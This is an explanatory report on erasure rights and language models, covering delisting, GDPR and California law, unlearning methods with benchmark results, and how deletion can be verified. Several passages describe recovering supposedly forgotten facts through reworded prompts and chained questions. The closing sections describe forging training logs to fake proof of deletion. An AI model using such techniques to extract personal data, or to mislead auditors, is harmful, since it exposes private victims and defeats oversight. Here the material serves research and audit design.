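Google hides a delisted page only from searches that include the person's name. In Google's own example, a man called John Smith gets an article about his trip to Paris delisted. A search for his name no longer shows the article, but a search for "trip to paris" still does. Delisting also depends on where the searcher is. Google hides the page on all its European sites, but on google.com it does so only for users in the requester's country. If Anna Lind got all 15 articles delisted in Sweden, someone in Canada who searched for her on google.com would still find them.

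Google also tells the website's owner, where possible, that it has delisted a page, and the owner can ask Google to review the decision. Google no longer passes on the requester's personal data, but an editor who sees that an old murder report has disappeared from some results can narrow the requester down to a few people.

The name-only rule made sense when search engines returned a list of links, because someone who hadn't searched for Anna Lind's name had to open an article to come across her. If someone asks an AI search product what the police changed after the trial, the product may read a delisted article and mention her in its summary, because the question doesn't contain her name. Google lists Search, Image Search, Video Search and Google News as the services its delisting process covers, so it is unclear how the process treats answers written by AI Mode. Filtering delisted names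 out of these answers would be closer to what the Court of Justice wanted, since a generated answer about a named person is even more of a profile than a list of links.

### Article 17 and its exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to erasure. They can invoke it on several grounds, for example that the organisation no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. For text from the web, the most useful ground is usually a successful objection under Article 21. AI developers generally rely on "legitimate interests" to justify collecting such text, since they have no consent from the people in it. Anna Lind can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the developer must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests.

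Article 17 doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data to exercise the right of freedom of expression and information. It also has exceptions for legal claims and for some archiving and research. A company that receives an erasure request can therefore cite newsworthiness as a reason to refuse, and it is the first to judge whether that reason is valid.

Article 85 separately requires each member state to reconcile data protection with free expression in its own law, and to exempt journalism from parts of the GDPR where necessary. These exemptions vary by country, and they explain why Anna Lind would find a Swedish newspaper's archive much harder to change than Google's results. A newspaper can usually rely on the exemption, but the Court of Justice indicated in *Google Spain* that a search engine could not, because it was not working solely for journalistic purposes. The same reasoning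 should apply to an AI developer that copies the newspaper's article into a training corpus. The developer can still cite its users' interest in information, but it would have to make that argument for each person who objects.

Neither the GDPR nor the delisting right covers people who have died. The regulation leaves their data to national law, which varies widely. Denmark protects a person's data for ten years after death, a period that would have ended in 2019 for Anna Lind. Italy and Spain let relatives exercise some of a dead person's rights. Sweden has no comparable rule.

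Relatives elsewhere therefore have to rely on data about themselves. That works well for the statement that Anna Lind's husband was murdered in 2009, which is as much about her as about him, and it also works for the street, where she may still live. But a description of his injuries, which may be what she most wants removed, concerns only him unless the text also identifies her. Parents of a murdered child have the same problem with articles that name the child but not them. Google classifies some requesters as acting for a dead person, so relatives evidently do make requests, but it doesn't publish how often they succeed.

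### Whether weights contain personal data

A person who asks a search engine for erasure lists the addresses of the pages. Staufer points out that a language model has no such addresses, because it stores what it has learned across its weights. The first legal question is whether the weights contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information remains personal data even if the person has made it public.

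In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not contain personal data. It reasoned that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, and that the model learns only which tokens tend to go together. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023 and compared models with statistical reports. On this view a person cannot demand erasure from the weights but can still make demands about a product's output, and the developer still needs a lawful reason to train on the data.

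The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so regulators must assess each model individually. To treat a model as anonymous, a regulator must find that the chances of extracting personal data from it and of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The regulator must consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

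*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, by Nolte, Finck and Meding of the University of Tübingen, goes further. They read the Board's opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data count as personal data. That is more than the quoted words say, though the Board's test is hard to pass and few large models are likely to pass it. They make four replies to the regulators in Hamburg and Denmark:

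- The GDPR doesn't care about format. A JPEG file of a face is personal data although nobody can read a face in its bytes.
- A statistical report can't answer a question about one person, but a user can type a name into a language model and get information about that person.
- Information doesn't have to be accurate to count. A partly wrong description can still identify somebody.
- Facts about people are in the weights, because researchers can edit them there.

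The second reply seems the strongest, but it depends on whether the answer comes from memorization, and the study of GPT-4o and EU residents found that many correct answers could have been guesses from the name. The fourth is the weakest. To support it, the researchers edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". A reworded prompt still produced "Trump". They chose a president to avoid exposing someone less known, so the test doesn't show whether the weights hold a private person's details. It does suggest that deleting a fact takes more than changing the answer to one question.

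They also describe data stored in weights as a form of pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes that someone can reverse, and note that pseudonymized data remain personal. In September 2025, however, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that such data need not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people in them. A developer could try to rely on that ruling, but it fits language models badly because anyone who has the model can query it, and the query usually includes the person's name.

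Copyright law offers a close parallel. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on memorized song lyrics in a suit that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. The court found that a model can hold a copy of a song even if it holds only probabilities, because simple prompts brought the lyrics back out. If weights can contain a lyric in that sense, it is hard to see why they could never contain a widow's name. The legal tests differ, however, because data protection law depends on whether someone can identify a person rather than whether a work is present. The songs were also well known and appear on far more web pages than any report of the Lind murder. In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, holding that a model that does not store the pictures it trained on is not an infringing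 copy of them.

Whether the GDPR covers a model matters less to Anna Lind than one might expect from the debate. A regulator could extract many facts about presidents from a large model, and that would probably be enough to bring it under the GDPR. But her erasure request covers only data about her. Under Article 11, an organisation can refuse the request if it can show that it cannot identify her in its data, unless she provides information that lets it do so. She would have to provide a lot, such as the articles, the thread and the sentences to test.

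Even then, the developer might find memorization that hardly counts. Cooper and colleagues showed that a model can memorize a passage yet be so unlikely to produce it that no user ever would. A legal test based on "reasonably likely" means would seem to exclude such a passage. Much also depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. Staufer notes that the lenient standard in the WikiMem tests, which requires only one success among all the phrasings, may be enough in law.

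The remedies differ less than the theories do. Nolte, Finck and Meding think weights are usually personal data, but they accept that some providers may be able to filter a product's output without changing the weights. France's regulator, the CNIL, took a similar position in its 2025 guidance for cases where retraining would be disproportionate. For a closed product such as ChatGPT, Anna Lind might get an output filter under either theory.

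The theories lead to different results when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer's filter does not cover downloaded copies. If the weights are personal data, everyone who uploads, downloads or adapts them needs a legal basis for doing so, as Nolte, Finck and Meding point out. Article 17 also requires an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data about an erasure request. If a widow wanted her street removed, the developer would have to try to notify people who had downloaded the model, which could draw attention to her. None of these duties would apply if Hamburg is right that the weights are not personal data.

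A company that breaches these rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So far, the legal uncertainty has mostly favoured developers, because a person whose request fails has to take a disputed question to a regulator or a court.

### California's different answer

California has settled by statute part of what European regulators still debate. Under AB 1008, an amendment to the state's consumer privacy act that took effect in January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information. This is closer to the position of Nolte, Finck and Meding than to Hamburg's, and several of the largest developers are based in California.

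*LLMs Are Not Databases*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, argues for a narrower reading. ICLE writes that California's privacy act doesn't expressly treat model weights as personal information, and that American law generally penalizes disclosure or misuse, not what a system holds internally. The first point is literally true, because AB 1008 refers to AI systems and not to weights. But it's hard to see how a system could output a memorized street that its weights did not in some form contain.

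ICLE's account of federal law is more convincing. ICLE reviews five privacy statutes, on health care, credit reports, children's online services, finance and video rental, and finds that each regulates particular businesses in particular dealings. None applies to a developer merely because its corpus included these kinds of information. A newspaper report of a victim's injuries is not a medical record under these laws, even after a developer copies it into a corpus.

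ICLE's case also rests on the claim that memorization is rare, but one of its main figures is misleading. It divides the 604 memorized passages in the GPT-2 study by all 600,000 samples to get a rate of about 0.1%, although the researchers had checked only 1,800 of those samples. ICLE's claim that models are unlikely to reproduce details about a private person that appear only once online is better supported, because it agrees with the planting experiments, but it would not help the people whose details are reproduced anyway.

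Whichever reading is right, two exclusions limit how much AB 1008 can help a private victim. California's definition of personal information excludes anything "publicly available", which includes what a business reasonably believes comes from widely distributed media. It also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern. If Anna Lind lived in California, both exclusions would probably cover the 15 news articles about her. A company would find it harder to apply them to her street, which a stranger posted in a forum and which has no bearing on the police reform.

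The other limit is that the right to delete covers only information a business has collected from the person. A developer collects from newspapers and forums, so she probably couldn't make it delete even the street. California has gone further than any European regulator in accepting that an AI system can hold personal information, but it gives her less recourse. Its right to correct inaccurate information may be more useful, because it isn't limited to information collected from the person. The exclusion for matters of public concern also protects only truthful statements, so a Californian in Holmen's position could argue that it doesn't cover a false murder story. A company might answer that it doesn't maintain a sentence its model made up.

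### What AI companies offer

Most removal procedures for chatbots go back to a dispute in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. Among other conditions for lifting the block, it required OpenAI to let people ask for false information about them to be corrected, or erased if correction was not technically possible. This applied even to people who had never used ChatGPT, who may include most of the private victims named in the training data.

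On the form it opened that year, OpenAI asked for the prompts that had made the model mention the person, along with evidence of the answers. Meta asked for similar evidence on its own form. A company can't check a complaint about an answer it hasn't seen. But someone who writes to Google about a search result has already seen it and can copy the address from the results page. Anna Lind would have to question a chatbot about her husband's murder until it gave an answer she could report, and the extraction research shows that a few short questions may miss information stored in the model's weights. If she found nothing, she would have no evidence to submit, though a model update could later cause the chatbot to name the street.

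When OpenAI grants an erasure request, it applies an output filter that, like Google's delisting, leaves the underlying record in place. The filter could protect a victim better than delisting, because OpenAI could apply it to any answer that contains her street, whatever the question. OpenAI doesn't publish totals as Google does, so nobody outside the company knows how many people make requests, how many succeed or whether any of them are victims.

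Nolte, Finck and Meding suggest how companies could answer access requests, in which people ask what an organisation holds about them. A developer could run a set of structured prompts, or let the person propose some, and vary the settings to see which details recur. It should also explain that it can't extract everything and that some answers may be invented. This would move much of the work from the widow, Anna Lind, to the company. She could ask for access first and use the results as evidence for erasure, although she would still have to tell the company what she was worried about.

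In October 2026 a court in Milan upheld a collective action by members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, over how Google Search handles erasure requests. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the court found Google's standardized, automated replies inadequate under Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR. The court ordered Google to change its procedure by 15 November. Google must let people send supporting documents and give understandable reasons when it refuses a request, according to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026).

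Google disagreed and said it would appeal. In Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026), a spokesperson said that dedicated teams examine each case meticulously. Google's own guidance describes a slightly different process, in which software sorts requests first and may process the straightforward ones without human review. That may be the only practical way to handle hundreds of thousands of requests a year, and the software could be quite good at recognizing a directory entry. A murder report seems much less suited to automation, because the decision depends on the requester's role in the story.

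The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Europe, and an appeal court may reverse it. But Articles 17 and 21 also apply to AI companies, so people could use the same argument against template answers like the one Holmen received from OpenAI. Knowing the company's reasons would especially help someone like Anna Lind. A refusal could mean that the company thinks the public should know about her, that it tested the model and found nothing about her, or that it never tested it. She could challenge the first reason before a regulator and answer the second with prompts that do bring up her information, but she can't tell from a template answer which reason applies.

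## Unlearning experiments: how well a person can be removed

Suppose a developer accepts Anna Lind's erasure request and agrees to remove what its model learned from the 15 articles and the forum thread. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but have nearly always tested them on small models and on invented or famous people.

### Retraining, in whole or in part

The surest way to remove a person is exact unlearning, in which the developer deletes the 16 pages and trains a new model from scratch, but this requires a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues used 200,000 processor hours to train the Hubble models, a family of about twenty, the largest with 8 billion weights. That is about four months of continuous work on their cluster of 64 graphics processors, and training a large commercial model takes far more computation.

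Requests also arrive at different times. *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of two people who write to a developer 31 days apart. If European law allows 30 days for each request, the developer can't handle both together and would have to retrain twice.

A developer can reduce the work of retraining by preparing for deletion before it trains a model. It splits the corpus into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions when a user asks a question. To delete a document, it retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This works well for one document. But if the developer split its corpus at random into 20 shards, Anna Lind's 16 pages would fall in about 11 of them on average, and the developer would have to retrain more than half the models. Each model would also learn from only a twentieth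 of the text, which is a serious handicap for language models.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method related to sharding. It uses a single model in which each source of text has its own component, called a sink, that engineers can later switch off. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens from C4 and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the C4 text into 5,000 groups by meaning and treated the books as one more group. With the Harry Potter sink on, the model continued the first novel's opening sentence with garbled prose about Hogwarts and Dudley.

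But the developer has to choose the groups before training. Grouping by meaning would probably put the Lind articles with reports of other murders, so switching off that group would remove those reports too. The researchers also tested much finer sources, which would suit a single person better, but someone would still have to label all 16 pages as one source years before she wrote.

### Running the training backwards

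Approximate methods start from the finished model, and the simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on text in the forget set, so that this text becomes less probable.

Suppose the model gives "widow" a probability of 0.4 at the right place in a sentence about Anna Lind. Cutting that to 0.04 raises the loss by 2.3, and every further tenfold cut raises it by the same amount, so the procedure has no natural end. It keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the word, and because the same weights produce everything else, the model's other abilities suffer. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse. In their tests,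 the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

The usual remedy is a retain term. At each step the model also trains normally on the retain set, which for Anna Lind would include text about the trial and the police reform. A variant penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions on that text. Either helps, but a retain set covers only a tiny part of what a model can do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent still collapsed even with a retain term.

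Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the push fade as the text becomes improbable. It minimizes this loss:

L = (2/β) · mean[log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)]

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a text in the forget set, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. The mean runs over the forget set. In effect, NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step for a text by a weight:

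W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

The weight starts at 1, when π equals π₀, and shrinks towards 0. The table continues the example of "widow", with π₀ = 0.4.

| Probability now | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.0004 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 0.0000004 | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues used β = 0.1, at which the push fades slowly. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

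The researchers tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that had learned about all 200, tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compared the result with a model that had learned only about the others. They then used a statistical test to check for differences between the two models on questions about the removed authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is fairly generous, because a test can miss a real difference. With 20 authors to remove, only NPO with a retain term met it while preserving most of the model's general ability.

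The model then gave fluent but wrong answers to questions about the removed authors. A retrained model would do much the same, so this counts as a success by the definition of unlearning. For Anna Lind it could be worse than doing nothing, since a model without the true story might generate the claim that her husband died in prison. A different method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set, which is safer for a private person. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tend to answer "I don't know" to questions about common knowledge.

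### Representations and single facts

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer takes as input. Representation misdirection (RMU) changes some of the layers so that they produce meaningless representations for text in the forget set and nearly the same representations as before for text in the retain set.

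*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 unlearning methods on email addresses from the Enron corpus and on the birth dates and birthplaces in TOFU's author profiles. RMU resisted attempts to recover the data better than methods that only train the model to give different answers, but it did more harm to the model's other abilities. Most of the methods mainly changed the final layers, which is one reason forgotten details can return.

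Another approach is to edit the model's weights directly. Engineers train a copy of the model on the forget set until it has thoroughly memorized the text, measure how much each weight changed, and subtract those changes from the original model.

Editing a single fact seems closest to what Anna Lind needs, because her main complaint is about one link between a name and a crime. In Staufer's summary, researchers look for the layers or neurons that contribute most when the model recalls a fact, then change or disable them. But when Nolte, Finck and Meding edited GPT-J's answer about the American president, a reworded question still produced the old answer. A victim would need the edit to hold however a stranger worded the question.

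### What the model should lose and keep

None of these methods decides what to forget. For Anna Lind, the developer could divide the material like this.

| Material | Set |
|---|---|
| That Anna Lind is the widow of the man murdered in 2009, in many wordings | Forget |
| The same fact in reverse, as an answer to "Who is the murdered man's widow?" | Forget |
| Her street, if tests show that the model can produce it | Forget |
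| The murder, the trial and the verdict, without her name | Retain |
| The change in police practice and the reasons for it | Retain |
| Other people called Lind, including other Anna Linds | Retain |
| The street as a place on the map | Retain |

Whole articles fit in neither set, so the developer would have to write new sentences from them and sort the sentences, perhaps with help from a language model.

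*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning real people, draws this kind of boundary around the novelist Stephen King. After unlearning, a model should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. This task is in one way simpler than the one in Anna Lind's case, because it removes everything about a person.

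The condition on the street may look odd, since the street is what she most wants removed. It comes from an experiment in *Confess What You Know*, in which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied requests that don't match what a model has memorized. They took 20 of TOFU's invented authors and sorted 15 facts about each into three groups of five. The model had learned the first group, which the request listed, and the second, which the request left out. The request also listed the third group, which the model had never seen.

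Before unlearning, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to the correct answers for all the facts it had learned. The researchers then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on the facts it knew that were listed in the request. The probability of those facts fell to 0.31. The probability of the omitted facts about the same people fell to 0.62, compared with 0.66 for facts about other authors. Unlearning some facts about a person therefore had almost no specific effect on the others.

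When the request also listed facts the model had never seen, the requested facts it did know ended at 0.29, about the same as before, but facts about other authors fell to 0.41. Based on their analysis of the weight changes, Kim and colleagues attribute most of this extra damage to the facts the model had never seen. They used gradient ascent without a retain term, so a better method would probably do less harm.

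The result still puts Anna Lind in an awkward position. If she lists too few facts, the model keeps the rest, but if she lists everything that worries her, she probably includes a street that the model never memorized, which may needlessly damage the model's knowledge of other people. To have her address removed, she would also have to give it to the developer.

Kim and colleagues propose getting the forget set from the model itself. Their software queries the model repeatedly about a person, breaks the answers into single facts, follows up with more questions, and keeps whatever the model outputs consistently, even if it is false. The software could therefore have supplied a forget set for Arve Hjalmar Holmen if ChatGPT had repeated its story about him. Staufer designed WikiMem partly for the same purpose. Jin and colleagues found that forget text generated by the model worked at least as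 well as Wikipedia passages and damaged related knowledge less, but they tested it on famous people. A model may mostly invent facts about someone it has barely memorized, and unlearning those would bring back the problem of unlearning facts it never learned.

A developer that still has its corpus could instead trace which records contain her details, as *OriginBlame* (2026) does. In its tests, forget sets built this way diluted the unlearning less than random ones, but every run left the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep.

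### What the remaining facts give away

Suppose the unlearning works, and the model no longer answers "the 2009 murder" when someone asks what Anna Lind is known for. It still retains the history of the trial, including that newspapers called the case the Lind murder, that the dead man's wife gave evidence, and that a witness called Anna had waited up for him. A user who asks for the wife's first name and then for the name of the case can identify Anna Lind from the two answers, and a model that reasons before answering could combine these facts in response to a single question.

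*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls the stricter goal deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can infer the removed fact from what the model keeps. An engineer has to find the other facts that imply it and decide which of them to remove. Removing the wife's first name does the least damage, because the model keeps the fact that the victim's wife testified. Removing the case's usual name would make the police reform harder to explain. Even with her name removed, a user who already knows that a woman called Anna lost her husband that year could connect her to the case, and no change to the weights would prevent it.

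Researchers have built tests for this problem. *Breaking Chains* (2024) examines questions that require a chain of facts. It proposes splitting each question into simple ones and checking the answers against a stored list of forgotten facts, which is closer to filtering than to unlearning. *GONE* (2026) generates chains of two and three steps. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds other forms of reasoning and attempts to recover forgotten facts, because most earlier tests used only simple chains.

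GONE uses facts about the same subject that are unconnected to the forgotten relation to test what a model has kept. This makes scores comparable, but it leaves out the hardest part of Anna Lind's case, where the facts worth keeping are the ones that lead back to her.

### News articles, famous people and planted biographies

MUSE is the closest of the benchmarks to crime reporting. Lee and colleagues took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and trained it further on BBC news articles that were too recent to be in its original training data. They randomly split the articles into 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain, then tried eight unlearning methods. The scores below measure how closely the model's output matches the true text or answer. A good method scores close to the retrained model in every column.

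| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Subtracting the weight change | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

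NPO with a retain term gave the least useful result for a victim, because the model could hardly recite the articles any more but still answered most of the questions about them. Gradient ascent with a retain term brought the model close to the retrained model on the forgotten articles but halved its score on the others. Subtracting the weight change left the model almost unchanged.

One published example from the retained articles is about a father whose son died in a bombing decades ago, and the model is asked who was affected. A model that forgot him would lose points. The researchers sorted the articles at random, so this reflects no judgment about him, but it shows that benchmarks reward a model for remembering a victim's story unless someone has put that story in the forget set.

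RWKU uses real people whom models learned about in their original training, which makes it more realistic than TOFU or MUSE. Jin and colleagues chose 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia and, in their main experiment, removed 100 of them one at a time. Before unlearning, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 79.6 on facts about the person and 90.7 on neighbouring facts, such as those about colleagues. NPO lowered these scores to 26.2 and 72.6, and gradient ascent lowered them to 41.9 and 79.0. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell by less than one point under either method, so a developer that checked only the exam would have missed the damage to neighbouring facts.

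Training the model to say "I don't know" cut its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4. On fill-in-the-blank sentences from the person's Wikipedia page, it still scored 72.7, down from 85.9, so the method had mostly taught the model to decline questions. Questions whose answer was the person's name also brought out supposedly lost knowledge. Someone who remembers the Lind murder but not the widow's name would ask that kind of question.

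It is unclear how these results carry over to a private victim, because none of the benchmarks includes a person covered by only a handful of articles. The weights contain far less about Anna Lind than about Stephen King, so a method has less to remove and fewer neighbouring facts to damage, but it might also have trouble finding something so faint.

Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) organized *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, a competition in unlearning. They trained two OLMo models to memorize short stories, invented biographies with phone numbers and home addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams had to make the models forget half of the documents and keep the other half. The 24 teams sent in code, which the organizers ran on documents the teams had never seen. The final score averaged how well the model forgot and kept the right documents, how well it resisted membership inference,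 and how well it did on a general knowledge exam.

The winning team scored 0.706 with the larger model, which has 7 billion weights. The runner-up scored 0.944 for forgetting and keeping the right documents but only 0.048 for membership inference, which means a tester could easily tell the forgotten biographies from ones the model had never seen. The runner-up's paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that the competition's measures are not enough to establish successful unlearning. A third team averaged 0.711, which would have won, but the organizers disqualified it because its model did too badly on the exam. That team's paper, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), reports a 46% fall in its exam score.

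In TOFU, MUSE and SemEval, the models learned the material in a short extra round of training just before unlearning. The Hubble models learned their planted biographies along with 500 billion tokens of web text, as a real model would. Wei and colleagues tried to make the 8-billion-weight Hubble model forget half of the biographies that appeared 256 times, and checked whether it kept the other half. They tested RMU and two other methods with many settings.

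No setting reached the target. All three methods weakened the model's memory of the chosen biographies, but also of the ones it should have kept. Using the biographies to be kept as the retain set, instead of general Wikipedia text, did not change the overall pattern. The test is difficult because the biographies follow a template and look much alike, but brief reports about the relatives of murder victims also look rather alike.

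Engineers can't easily predict who else a removal will affect. Chen and colleagues gave each method only some of the email addresses to remove and measured how far the forgetting spread to the rest. The spread correlated strongly with whether two addresses pulled the weights in similar directions (0.73), and hardly at all with who had corresponded with whom (−0.04). A retain set of Anna Lind's relatives and namesakes, though a natural choice, could therefore miss the people most at risk of collateral damage.

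### One request after another

If an AI developer received 1% as many erasure requests as Google received from Europeans in 2024, it would have about five a day.

*FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that one removal by gradient ascent barely affects a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, but that 25 in a row cause a rapid decline on both what the model should keep and what it should forget. At five requests a day, the developer would reach 25 in five days. Handling requests in monthly batches, as *ICCU* (2026) suggests, would mean removing about 150 people at a time. In Jin and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent started to destroy the model at 30 people, and NPO could not remove large groups without losing other abilities, while only the "I don't know" training remained stable.

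Successive unlearning requests do more damage when they cover similar data. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls this cascading degradation. Removing one set of data partly removes similar data, so when a later request covers that data, the same procedure changes the weights more than necessary. Victims' requests would be similar, since most would ask a model to separate a name from a crime.

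Methods from 2026 handle successive removals better. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied four removals in a row to MUSE's news articles. A variant of NPO lost 37.1% of its score on retained knowledge over the four rounds. With an added term that separates the representations of forgotten and retained text, it lost 3.0%. But forgetting weakened with each round, its score falling from 0.839 to 0.604, so people whose requests came later were removed less thoroughly. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) restricts each new change to minimize interference with earlier ones. On TOFU and RWKU, this preserved more of the model's ability without weakening the forgetting.

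That method also works without the data of people already removed, which matters for privacy. A developer that has honoured Anna Lind's request should no longer have her data, so it can't use the data to check whether removing the next person has brought her story back.

### Filters and the next model

An output filter avoids most of these problems. It leaves the weights alone, so the model doesn't degrade as requests accumulate, and the developer can reverse a wrong decision. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) argues that researchers should compare unlearning methods with simple measures like this. On TOFU, a filter either lets the model's answer through or replaces it with a fixed response.

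An even simpler method is to tell the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this lowered Llama 3's score on the person from 79.6 to 12.8, further than any method that changed the weights. It worked less well on Phi-3, a smaller model (51.8 to 36.0). It also lowered Llama 3's score on related people from 90.7 to 55.7. The pretense can be unconvincing. In the guardrail tests, a Llama 2 model said it had never heard of the time-travel device in Harry Potter while describing itself as blinking and giggling nervously, and the researchers counted this as correct unlearning. If a chatbot reacted that way to Anna Lind's name, a user would conclude it was hiding something.

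For a product that runs on the developer's own computers, a filter currently looks like the better way to protect a single victim, because it takes effect immediately and also covers retrieved pages. Unlearning has a clearer advantage for published weights, which a filter can't protect. But it only helps there if it is done before publication, and most victims will not learn that a model has memorized them until afterwards.

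The developer can also leave the 16 pages out of the next model. This gives the result of exact unlearning with almost no extra computation, because the developer will train that model anyway. Searching a large training corpus for the pages is practical. Wei and colleagues searched more than 500 billion tokens for documents that matched the texts they were about to plant. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total, and a manual check found few mistakes. A search like this would find reprints of the articles more easily than a retelling in different words.

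Leaving the pages out of future training data does not change the current model, which may stay in use for months or years. The developer would also have to keep a record of the pages or the victim's name, and filter every new corpus against it for as long as the articles stay online.

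## Verification: what can be proved about deletion

Suppose the developer tells Anna Lind that its model has forgotten her. She can check this only by prompting the product. A regulator could demand the weights, the training records and a demonstration of the method. The developer has the most evidence, because it holds the original model and the forget set, but it also has the strongest interest in a good result.

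Failed deletion is easier to show than successful deletion, because a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers didn't ask the right question.

### Different data, the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer could reach the same weights with or without a given piece of data, so the weights alone cannot prove that a model never learned from that data.

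At each training step, the procedure takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce nearly the same average. If one batch contained the forum thread with Anna Lind's street, the developer could search for a batch without the thread that would have changed the weights by almost the same amount. The researchers call this forging. Because the substitute batch leads to nearly the same model, the developer could claim that its weights are already those of a model trained without the thread, and leave them unchanged.

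Larger batches make forging easier. Let μ be the average change over all possible examples, σ² a measure of how much single examples vary around it, and b the number of examples in a batch. The probability that a batch's change lies at least ε away from μ is then at most

σ² / (b·ε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches within ε of μ are within 2ε of each other, so either could replace the other if the checker tolerates an error of that size.

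A developer that claims to have retrained its model could submit a log of the data used at each step and the resulting weights. The checker would repeat the steps and accept the log if the results were close enough. But the developer can forge this log from the original training log by swapping the data in the few steps that used the thread and leaving all the recorded weights unchanged. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps produced weights at a distance of about 0.000001 from the recorded ones.

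They conclude that a developer can prove deletion only by proving what process it followed. The developer would have to use a procedure designed for outside inspection and show that it ran that procedure on data from a known source. Checking this would cost too much for an ordinary person, so they suggest that a trusted regulator do it.

Later work suggests that forging is harder in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that a checker can easily detect existing forgeries, because the substitute batches don't match closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that very few possible examples could replace a given one in a single step, but leaves open what a developer could do over several steps. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that the developer followed the unlearning procedure and adds defences against two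 known kinds of forging.

None of this makes it possible to verify deletion by inspecting the weights. For Anna Lind, though, an incomplete search is probably a bigger risk than fraud. If the 15 articles about her are reprints and the developer deletes only one, then even without any forgery, training on the other 14 will push the weights in almost the same direction.

### What the tests miss

The easiest test is to ask the model directly, but the result can depend on how the question is asked. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rewording questions, or putting five example questions first, could raise accuracy on supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. They tested hazardous scientific knowledge, not facts about people.

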